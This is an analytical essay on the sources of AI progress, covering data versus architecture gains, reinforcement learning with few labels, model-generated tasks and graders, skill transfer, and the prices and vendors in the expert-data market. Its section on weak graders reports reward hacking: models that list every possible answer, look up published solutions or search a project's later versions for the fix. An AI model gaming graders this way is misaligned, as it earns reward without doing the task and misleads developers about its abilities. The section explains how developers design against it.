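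Anson Ho, the lead author of both papers, wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that his best guess is now that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He finds this rate odd because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different. He thinks that better data explains most of the gap, and that some design improvements save more compute in larger training runs.

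### The claim that algorithmic progress is mostly data progress

Ho credits the argument about data to the researcher Beren Millidge, who argued in an August 2025 essay that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress over the previous three years or so was really progress in data. One of his examples is Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to a larger training dataset that is much closer to the tasks benchmarks measure. Nobody has released a model trained with GPT-4's compute on GPT-3's data, so the effect of data is easy to mistake for the effect of scale.

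Millidge described his evidence as "theoretically just vibes" and proposed a test. Researchers could train a 2022 model design and a 2025 model design with the same compute, once each on 2022 data and once each on 2025 data, to see how much of the gains came from data and how much from design. He expected most of them to come from the data.

### Crossing recipes with corpora

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 8 September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran a larger version of this test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe (a network design, optimiser and training settings) and one public text corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest,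 UltraFineWeb, draws on crawls of the whole web and filters them much more carefully.

Patel and Han trained models from scratch with different combinations of recipe and corpus, on five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. For each combination and budget, they used the loss on held-out text from the same corpus to look for the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. They couldn't use loss to compare models trained on different corpora, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks with mostly multiple-choice questions.

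To get a compute multiplier for data, Patel and Han took the score that the 2019 corpus reached with 10^19 FLOP, found the smallest budget at which the 2025 corpus reached the same score, and divided the first budget by the second. The multiplier was 12.0, so the 2025 corpus needed only about 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP. The multiplier for the 2025 recipe was 3.7, which means it needed about 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP. Patel and Han describe this as 3.24 times more gain from data than from models. But multipliers compound, so it makes more sense to compare their logarithms. By that measure, about two-thirds of the gain came from data and one-third from models.

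| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Multiplier per year | Over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Better model recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Product of the two | 1.87 | about 44 |
| Both together, as measured | 1.57 | about 15 |

The last two rows show that the savings overlap, because the 2025 recipe and corpus together saved only about a third as much compute as the separate results would suggest. This complicates Patel and Han's conclusion that the gains are mostly independent, which they based on a grid of all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. They predicted each score by adding one number for the recipe and one for the corpus to the overall average, and this explained 88% of the variation. Scores can add up this way even if the compute savings don't multiply, for instance if scores rise faster with compute at small budgets than at large ones. They trained only one model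 per combination, so the other 12% could reflect real interactions or chance.

With Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP trains a small model, of about 290 million parameters, on about 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has enough text for that without repeating any. The experiment therefore measures data quality and doesn't test what happens when a developer runs short of text.

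The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. The Pile, a corpus that mixes 22 sources including scientific papers, patents and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that much of this material doesn't help with OLMES questions, which are in ordinary English prose. A test of coding might have favoured the Pile. At the largest budget, the recipe from GPT-NeoX, an open model, did worse than GPT-2's despite a lower loss on held-out text. This mismatch may be noise in the benchmark scores. Patel and Han also expect the uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars, because they could tune only a few training settings.

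They also warn against concluding that model research mattered little. They think its main contribution was making much larger training runs possible by preventing failures that small runs rarely encounter. A multiplier estimated from runs of 10^19 FLOP can't reflect that benefit. The original GPT-2 recipe might not work at all at the scale of a modern training run, however much compute the developer used.

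### Design improvements that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied network design instead. They work mainly at MIT FutureTech, which studies trends in computing. The estimates of progress at fixed compute in Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms are based on this research. Scale-dependent improvements are those whose compute multiplier grows with the size of the training run.

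Researchers first changed one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Pre-normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals before each step of processing, improved efficiency the most, by a factor of 1.87. When they reversed four changes made since 2017 all at once, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the older one, although multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55.

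They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the leading design for language before 2017. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. In the fitted curves, avoidable loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. With those exponents, every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the Transformer's efficiency advantage.

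Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, gives a saving of about 3,360-fold:

- The move from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352.
- The move to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and tokens, from an earlier rule that spent too much compute on parameters, accounts for 3.7.
- Other improvements account for 2.6.

The first two make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. An earlier version of the study, which MIT FutureTech summarised, put their share at 91% for a larger budget typical of 2025.

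The total is very uncertain because the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters and the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the tested budgets. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two large changes still account for most of the gain. They treat mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, as a fixed twofold saving. Forethought cites two other studies that estimate savings of sevenfold and twentyfold, growing with compute. If so, scale-dependent changes would matter even more.

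The study trained every model on the same web corpus, C4, and judged each by its loss on that corpus, so it didn't test the effect of better data. The researchers estimated from other people's work that better datasets had saved at most a factor of three, but they considered this too uncertain to include in the total.

### Which claims conflict

Patel and Han's result and the MIT result mostly concern different changes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and looked for the best balance of parameters and tokens for every recipe, including the oldest. Their experiment therefore left out the gains from adopting the Transformer and from balancing parameters and tokens better, the two changes that dominate the MIT result. The two studies broadly agree about the refinements made to Transformers since their early versions.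 The savings at small scale are modest, and combining improvements saves much less than multiplying their individual savings would suggest.

The yearly rates of software progress also measure different things:

| Study | Comparison | Gains from data | Compute multiplier per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Published models, scored on standard texts | Included | 2.8 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Published models, scored on many benchmarks | Included | 6 |
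| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTMs to modern Transformers, extended to 2023 compute | Left out | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | 2019 to 2025 recipes and corpora, at up to 10^19 FLOP | Included, for public corpora | 1.57 |

The estimates based on published models cover the large runs in which scale-dependent improvements save the most, but they depend heavily on statistical assumptions. Patel and Han's estimate comes from a controlled experiment but misses improvements that appear only at larger scale. It also leaves out better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and techniques that make finished models cheaper to run. So a rate of 1.57 doesn't show that the higher estimates are wrong.

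Studies conflict on whether a given improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that it does, because they lacked the data to test this, but the MIT experiments suggest that it doesn't. If the MIT result is right, part of the measured progress came from using an old idea on larger computers. The study also shows that the choice of baseline can mislead. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers with the twofold saving fixed.

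The estimates for data are also hard to reconcile. Patel and Han found a twelvefold saving over six years, but the MIT group allowed at most a threefold saving over a longer period. Some of the difference may come from UltraFineWeb, which is newer than the datasets behind the MIT figure. Gundlach and colleagues relied on a comparison of datasets at budgets of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Most older web datasets in it were within a factor of three of one another, but the team that made the comparison claimed a tenfold saving for its own new dataset, DCLM-Baseline. If that claim is right, large savings from data continue up to about a thousand times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs.

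Millidge's claim is broader than anything these experiments tested, since it includes synthetic data, expert answers and RL environments, while Patel and Han compared public text corpora. Their result supports his claim for pretraining at small scale but doesn't address the rest.

### How long better selection can keep helping

Most of the corpora in Patel and Han's experiment are different selections from Common Crawl, which they describe as a finite stock. The best selections discard almost all of the crawl. DCLM-Baseline, for example, keeps about 1% of it, or 3.8 trillion tokens. Qwen3's training set has 36 trillion tokens, so training on that many from DCLM-Baseline alone would mean going through it more than nine times.

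Larger models may also need less data filtering. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl and on filtered versions of the same samples. With little compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. But on a sample of 670 million tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters did better after enough training when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of five filtered versions. The larger models even learned something from pages with their words in random order.

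The larger the sample, the more training it took for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook text filtered in the same way as RefinedWeb after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues projected that, for a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, this would take a training run of about 10^30 FLOP, which is 2,000 times their estimate of the largest current pretraining runs and ten times the size projected for 2030 in one forecast. Filtering should therefore remain worthwhile for some years, although the best filter may become looser as compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reported a similar pattern in models trained on images and captions. Keeping only a tenth of the data improved results when compute was limited but worsened them when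 it was plentiful.

The text that filters discard is therefore a reserve, but an expensive one to use. A training run of 10^30 FLOP is about 20 times the size at which Villalobos and colleagues expected public text to run out. Looser filters could bring some of the discarded text into use sooner.

If gains from selecting data stopped and gains from model recipes continued at Patel and Han's rate, progress would fall from 1.57-fold to 1.24-fold a year, and efficiency would take about 39 months to double instead of about 18. These figures come from small models, so they only illustrate how much could depend on data. The forum post *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, which shares Millidge's essay, predicts slower progress than people expect once data runs out between 2028 and 2031. Millidge thought that algorithms might contribute more as the easy gains from data declined, and saw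 early signs of this in new network designs and optimisers.

Patel and Han say that they have no active reason to expect a stall, and that whether one happens depends on how well synthetic data can extend the supply. They also cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that automated researchers could find many of the kinds of data improvements made in the past by training models on different selections of data and comparing the results. If so, AI systems may speed up the search for better data, though they would still be searching the same web. Patel and Han also acknowledge that many of the gains of the past two years came from RL, which their experiment doesn't cover.

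## Experiments on how many labelled examples a model needs

The RL gains that Patel and Han left out depend on labelled data. Researchers have tested how many labelled examples post-training needs, whether programs can supply the labels, and how far the resulting skills carry over to other tasks.

### From ImageNet to automatic checking

The worry about scarce labelled data dates from image recognition in the 2010s. ImageNet, released in 2009, contained millions of photographs that online workers had labelled by what they showed. In 2012 a neural network trained on about 1.2 million of them won the annual ImageNet competition by a wide margin. For years afterwards, developers who wanted better vision systems usually paid for more labelled pictures, and a new task, such as finding tumours in scans, needed a new set.

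Pretraining on unlabelled text removed most of the need for labelled examples in language tasks. Developers needed labels again when they wanted models to follow instructions. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to roughly 13,000 prompts and ranked alternative answers to roughly 33,000. This was far fewer labelled examples than ImageNet has. The pretrained model could already write, so it only had to learn from the labels what kind of writing people wanted.

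Later that year Anthropic replaced some of the human raters with a language model. In its method, Constitutional AI, the model compares two answers against a short list of written principles and picks the one that fits them better. A reward model then learns from these choices as it would from human ones. People still wrote the principles and rated answers for helpfulness.

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers needs only a program that checks the result, not a judge. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero from a pretrained model, without any example solutions. Its score on AIME, a hard maths competition for American school students, rose from about 16% to over 70%. Somebody still had to supply the problems and their answers, but a single short answer can be used to check any number of attempts.

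### Very small training sets

Meta's 2023 LIMA experiment fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. The 2025 s1 experiment applied a similar approach to reasoning. A model trained on 1,000 selected questions scored 50% on AIME, a 30-question maths exam, while one trained on all 59,000 candidate questions scored 53%, a difference of one question. However, the worked solutions came from a Google model, so s1 depended on another developer's much larger training run.

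In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters on a single maths problem. They then tested it on maths and seven other subject groups, including physics, chemistry and biology.

| What the model learned from | Maths score (%) | Average over all eight groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 20.4 | 6.4 |
| One prealgebra problem shown in the prompt, with no training | 22.3 | 19.4 |
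| RL on MATH, a set of about 8,000 problems | 37.2 | 19.5 |
| RL on 1,389 problems selected from MATH | 38.0 | 25.0 |
| RL on one prealgebra problem | 38.0 | 29.2 |

The last row is less surprising given the second, where showing the untrained model one example raised its average as much as training on all of MATH did. Much of the improvement outside maths therefore probably came from learning how to answer a question at all. Finding the one problem also took extra training, as Li and colleagues chose it using scores from an earlier run on the whole problem set. A geometry problem chosen in the same way left the model worse at maths than before (15.5%). Training on one problem saved labels but not compute, because the model attempted it about 287,000 times (128 copies per step, 16 attempts per copy and 140 steps).

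Other experiments add examples from related subjects. In *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that when a model trains on very few examples, its attempts soon become too similar for it to discover better ones. They added selected general-purpose problems to keep the attempts varied, and 32 examples from the target subject then worked as well as or better than 1,000. This could help where specialist examples are expensive and general ones are not.

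### Why so few can be enough

One explanation is that RL mostly brings out abilities that the model already has. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from, sampling eight answers to each physics or maths problem. Yang divided each change in score into three parts:

- Finishing is reaching an answer before the token limit.
- Reliability is being right more often once finished.
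- Reach is solving problems that the original model got wrong all eight times, minus problems lost in the same way.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from models finishing their answers, and the original models closed most of that gap when given more tokens. Where the original models already finished, RL made them more reliable. Solving problems that the original models couldn't added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and just five or so held up.

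All the models had already been trained to reason at length, and none had more than 32 billion parameters. Other researchers report that much longer RL does expand the set of problems a model can solve. But if Yang is broadly right, a few labels are enough to improve a model at tasks it can nearly do, and the hard part is teaching it tasks it can't do.

### Tasks that always fail or always pass

RL has a specific difficulty with such tasks. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at one task, and each attempt receives an advantage:

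advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one attempt in eight succeeds and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of +2.6 and each failure gets −0.4. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from those attempts, and the compute spent on them is wasted.

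If the model passes a task with probability q, the chance that a group of G attempts teaches nothing is q^G + (1 − q)^G:

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 that teach nothing | Groups of 64 that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 27% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |
| 70% | 6% | almost none |
| 95% | 66% | 4% |

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at firms that build RL environments. Several wanted tasks that the model passes at least 2% or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggestion was to drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. So a labelled task is useful for only a limited time, and a developer whose models are improving needs a steady supply of harder tasks.

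Partial credit makes hard tasks more useful. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, scored each attempt by the share of checks it passed, so an attempt that met 3 of 12 requirements got 0.25. The model could then learn from differences between failed attempts. However, somebody has to write the separate checks.

Expert help, such as worked examples, can also get a model to its first success, but not reliably. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, put worked examples in the prompt early in training and gradually removed them. This raised success rates on five reasoning tasks and also helped with Q, a programming language quite unlike the mainstream ones. Yang tried five ways of giving an 8-billion-parameter model the physical setup of problems it almost never solved, but none clearly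 beat plain reinforcement learning on new problems.

### Tasks and graders written by models

Developers can also ask models to write the tasks. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a language model works inside a copy of a website, sets a task such as sorting apartments by price and naming the first, and writes a program that checks the result. The number of tasks is then hardly a limit. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) generated 1,040 environments for $80 in model fees. *AgentMercury* (2026) generated 43,300 tasks but used only 3,200 in its RL run.

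Good graders are hard to get. In *UI-Mate* (2026), a grader has to give 0 to the starting state of a task and 1 to a finished reference solution. This catches graders that pass or fail everything, but not graders that accept only the reference. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a second stage that stress-tests and repairs graders. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) warns that tests written after the reference solution can easily reject other valid answers.

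A generated task may also be impossible. *Endless Terminals* (2026) discarded about half of its tasks because OpenAI's o3 model failed them 16 times in a row. This filter removes broken tasks, but it also has a 44% chance of removing a sound task that o3 solves 5% of the time. *AutoGym* (2026) reports the opposite problem, that tasks written in one pass often look hard but aren't.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested which kind of extra data helps most by separately varying the number of environments, tasks and attempts per task, on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They measured error as the negative logarithm of the success rate and fitted a power law for each kind of data. For an 8-billion-parameter model on maths and code, the exponents were 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number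 of environments therefore removes about 25% of the error that adding environments could eventually remove. Doubling the tasks removes 16% of the corresponding error, and doubling the attempts 7%. The three kinds of data ranked in the same order in all 21 settings they tried. When there were few environments, extra tasks helped very little.

Variety also helped in *DeliveryGym* (2026), a simulation of delivery work. Training on eight city maps instead of one raised the model's earnings by 61%, with the same number of attempts. In *Agent-World* (2026), increasing the number of generated environments from zero to about 2,000 raised the average score on four tests from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500.

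Synthetic data didn't fully replace real data. He et al. estimate that results start to deteriorate at about 9 synthetic environments per real one, 3.4 synthetic tasks per real task, and 1.4 synthetic attempts per real attempt. On those figures, a developer can use synthetic data to extend a collection of real environments much further than a collection of real tasks.

### How models exploit weak graders

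When a grader gives full marks to bad work, it produces a false label, and RL reinforces the bad work as it would good work. This is called reward hacking. Pang and Wang (2026) guard against a simple case of it in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, where a model has to find several inputs that make a function produce a given output. If the grader only counted correct inputs, the model could get full marks by listing every possible string. Their grader therefore divides the number of correct inputs by the number submitted when the model submits more than requested. A model that submits 100 strings, two of them correct, scores 0.02.

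The loopholes in real tasks are less obvious. Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that search for a published solution, or look through a code project's later versions to find the fix. They said the most important quality in a task is that it resists such tricks, and one founder said achieving this takes many rounds of revision. Models had become better at not cheating over the previous year, but the concern remained.

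Loopholes do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 1% of attempts and uses a loophole in 5%. Five out of six rewarded attempts are then cheats, so training mostly reinforces cheating. If the model solved the task honestly in half its attempts and still used the loophole in 5%, only one rewarded attempt in eleven would be a cheat. Automatic labels therefore need more careful checking as developers move to harder tasks, and that checking takes skilled people.

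With partial credit, a model might earn points for a new feature even if it broke something that used to work. Mehta and colleagues therefore gave zero to any attempt that failed a test of existing behaviour.

### Do the skills carry over to work that is hard to check?

Most professional work can't be checked against a set of known correct answers. If skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to this work, developers can rely mainly on labels generated by programs. Otherwise, each kind of work will need its own human judgements. I think whether skills carry over matters more to the claim that scarce labels could slow AI progress than any of the results on tiny training sets.

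In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts at a time, varying the kind of prompt and whether an answer checker or a reward model scored its replies. The last two columns show how often, on open-ended requests, a judge preferred the model's replies over a reference model's.

| Training prompts | Scored by | MATH500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
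|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions from many subjects | Checker | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Open-ended chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on checkable maths improved open-ended replies, but only to a limited extent. A model trained on 230,000 checkable questions scored about the same (30.3% and 65.0%), so more of this training would not have helped. Transfer in the other direction was much better. Training on chat prompts with a reward model, without reference answers, raised the maths score almost as much as training on maths problems did.

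The amount of data needed also differed. With 1,000 chat prompts the maths score had already reached 76.4%, and 5,000 prompts added less than three points. The AlpacaEval score went from 34.8% to 61.2% over the same range and was still climbing. (The larger sets also got more training steps, so this isn't purely an effect of data.)

This result still depends on human labels, because the reward model was trained on a large set of human preferences, though developers can reuse such a model many times. The judge was also a language model. A second judge gave much lower scores but ranked the runs in the same order. Chat replies are a rough stand-in for a legal opinion or a research plan, where an expert may need hours to find a mistake.

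Results on more realistic work are encouraging, but only cover tasks that programs can check. Mehta and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model on 1,700 coding tasks written by experts, in about one pass. Its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks, including from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing software. Its score also rose from one to five out of 20 on SWE-Marathon, whose projects can take hours, unlike anything in the training set. Before training, the median failed attempt on DeepSWE had passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In the examples the team read, the trained model kept track of every requirement and tested its own work more thoroughly. The same group had earlier trained a model on office work, with no programming tasks, and its score on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

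The team works for Surge AI, which sells tasks like these, and didn't compare them with cheaper tasks or a smaller set. But Yang's results fit the same explanation. Sixteen of the 20 RL models started from models that nearly always finished within the token limit. All sixteen became more reliable at physics, although most had trained almost entirely on maths. Habits such as checking one's work may carry over to many kinds of task, and seem much more likely to do so than specialist knowledge.

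A model can learn a method that works but drop it when problems in the same format become harder. Pang and Wang trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 50,000 of their function puzzles until it got about 90% right, usually by working backwards from the output. Its accuracy stayed above 80% when they asked for more answers, but fell to 6% on functions that changed the length of the string. On those functions, the model largely stopped working backwards and guessed whole strings until it ran out of tokens. One founder similarly told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others.

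Pang and Wang then replaced half of the training tasks with puzzles that had only one answer. These puzzles were no harder overall and looked less like the tests, yet the model trained on the new mix worked backwards almost twice as often on unfamiliar problems and solved many more of them. This is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that variety matters more than quantity, but it also suggests that developers can't easily predict which tasks will help. A developer who wants better legal drafting may have to pay for many kinds of task and test which ones improve it.

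## Prices, spending and interviews in the market for expert data

Developers already pay for many kinds of task, so their spending is also evidence of whether expert data is scarce. Expert data means the answers, demonstrations, grading rubrics and tasks that paid specialists write for training.

### What a price can reveal

A developer that pays $2,000 for a training task expects to gain at least that much from it. The price doesn't show that such tasks are scarce, because a task that takes a lawyer 12 hours to write will be expensive even if thousands of lawyers are willing to write one.

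Expert data is a binding constraint only if developers would buy more good tasks at the going price but can't get them. A high price doesn't show this, because even at a high price, a developer that can buy as many good tasks as it wants will keep buying until another dollar spent on tasks helps no more than another dollar spent on compute. Signs of a binding constraint would include vendors turning work away, or experts earning much more from AI companies than from their usual jobs.

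### What developers pay

The most detailed public prices come from Barber and Denain's interviews, which Epoch AI published in January 2026. Nine of the 18 interviewees spoke on calls and nine answered in writing. Barber and Denain don't say how they chose these people, or how many worked for AI developers and how many for start-ups that sell to them. Many of the quotations come from start-up founders, who benefit if developers believe that good tasks are hard to find.

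Several interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Complex software engineering tasks can cost $20,000, but rarely do. Environments cost more. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) gives a price of about $20,000 for a copy of a website, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

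Prices in China are similar, though for a different product. According to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese account of the industry, a record of a user's actions sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of someone doing a piece of work can sell for about 10,000 yuan ($1,500).

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as ordinary ones. A vendor who could sell the same task to four or five developers would need about that much to give up the other sales, so the higher price doesn't necessarily indicate scarcity.

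The interviewees' comments on quality are more informative. One founder said that "finding the experts isn't that hard", but that managing them and checking their work is. A researcher at a newer lab said it was difficult to find supervisors and to make sure that contractors weren't using a language model to do the work. Another founder said that the only thing limiting the company's revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required standard. This is the study's most direct evidence of a binding constraint, because it implies that buyers would have bought more tasks, but it is only one seller's account.

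Even well-known benchmarks can contain faulty tasks. OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified after it checked 138 tasks that models often failed and found serious problems in 59.4% of them.

### From crowd workers to specialists

Data work used to consist mainly of labelling pictures and text, which people could do online with little training. Vendors now recruit doctors, lawyers, bankers and mathematicians to design tasks and write reference solutions and grading rubrics. Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, a profile of one of the largest vendors, dates an important part of this change to 2022–2024, when developers began to rely more on post-training.

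The Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (Dagens PS) reports that pay averages $111 an hour at Mercor, a vendor that hires specialists for AI developers. AI trainers in general average $31, and simple tasks pay $12 to $25. All of these figures come from Mercor. One doctor said Mercor paid him the same hourly rate he earned as a physician. If that is typical, vendors are paying specialists roughly what they earn elsewhere, with little extra for scarcity.

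Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claims that demand is three to four times what the company can supply. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Mercor raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). His claim is also hard to reconcile with the company's statement, reported in Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, that it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants. *Humans in the machine* also describes a contractor at an unnamed vendor whose client cut the time allowed for each task while the project's workforce tripled. Plenty of people seem willing to do the work, but the number who can do it well enough may be much smaller.

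That number could shrink as models improve. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, writes problems for Surge AI that he is convinced no model will solve for two years. According to Dagens PS, he then gives them to the latest ChatGPT and gets the answer in half an hour. A model learns nothing from a task it always solves, so a developer may run short of people who can write hard enough problems even if ordinary mathematicians are easy to hire.

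### Vendors' revenue and what contractors keep

Vendors usually report gross revenue, which is everything their customers pay, and pass most of it on to contractors. Many also quote annualised revenue, which scales up a recent month's sales to a full year. For a fast-growing company, this figure is much more than it earned in the past year.

Most of the available figures come from leaked documents or unnamed sources. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises a financial document on Mercor that The Information obtained. The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* covers Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates. Inc. Russia repeats TechCrunch's figures for Micro1. Kourabi and Patel estimated about $1 billion a year for Surge AI in January, while *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau,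 2026) gives $1.4 billion for 2025.

| Vendor | Gross revenue | What the vendor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026; $2 billion annualised in June | About a third |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion annualised, up from $550 million in January 2026 | Not reported |
| Surge AI | $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year | Not reported |
| Micro1 | $500 million annualised, up from $100 million eight months earlier | $150 million to $200 million a year |

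Contractors receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, citing Bloomberg. On billings of $2 billion a year, that leaves Mercor with $600 million to $800 million. Mercor says it pays contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, which is slightly more than 70% of its billings. Inc. Russia reports that Micro1 keeps 60% to 70% of its revenue, but the figures Inc. Russia gives imply 30% to 40%, so it probably swapped Micro1's share with the contractors'.

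Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子. If experts were becoming harder to find, they should be able to demand a larger share of what customers pay, making the margin more likely to fall. The rise is only weak evidence against a shortage, though, because Mercor may also be selling more products that need little new labour.

Vendors' rapid growth suggests they can expand supply quickly. Handshake's AI training business was making $5 million to $10 million on an annualised basis a year before it approached $1 billion. After Meta invested in Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, several AI developers stopped using it and other vendors took over the work.

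### What a billion dollars buys

According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. In the same month, Hovde's *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (2025) put each leading lab's spending on data annotation at roughly $1 billion a year.

One billion dollars buys 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, or 5 million at $200 each. If the quoted prices are for tasks that other developers can also buy, exclusive rights would cut this to between 100,000 and 1.25 million. Some of the money would also have to be spent on the environments themselves. Even 100,000 tasks is about four times the 24,667 coding tasks that DeepSeek extracted from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel.

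The work wouldn't need many people either. If contractors received two-thirds of $1 billion in spending, at Mercor's average of $111 an hour, that would pay for about 6 million hours, or 3,000 people working full time for a year. Mercor says its network already has more than 100,000 experts.

The time per task is a bigger problem. Those 6 million hours allow about 12 hours for each $2,000 task but only 72 minutes for each $200 task. In that time, somebody has to write the task, build the grader and look for ways a model could cheat. A developer who buys 5 million $200 tasks will probably get many bad ones.

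### Do cheap tasks waste compute?

A bad task also wastes the compute a developer uses to train on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that cheap tasks therefore cost developers more than they save. The three work at Mechanize, which sells RL tasks, so they would gain if developers paid more.

Their calculation has three steps:

- A model uses about 500,000 tokens in one attempt. At $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged for output from its Grok 4 model, this costs $7.50.
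- Each training run makes 64 attempts at a task, which costs $480.
- A developer uses the task in five runs, which brings the total to $2,400.

They argue that spending $2,400 of compute on a $100 task is like putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. They treat data and compute as complements, the low-elasticity case from the discussion of theory. They estimated that paying much less than about $500 for a task was already inefficient, and predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

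The $2,400 figure depends on several assumptions. Erdil and colleagues said that attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens in August 2025, and they extended a trend of fivefold growth a year to reach 500,000. They also valued compute at the price customers pay, which is right only if the developer could have sold the same computing time. A developer with spare capacity would lose less. The number of attempts comes from the training of DeepSeek-R1, and other developers may use fewer.

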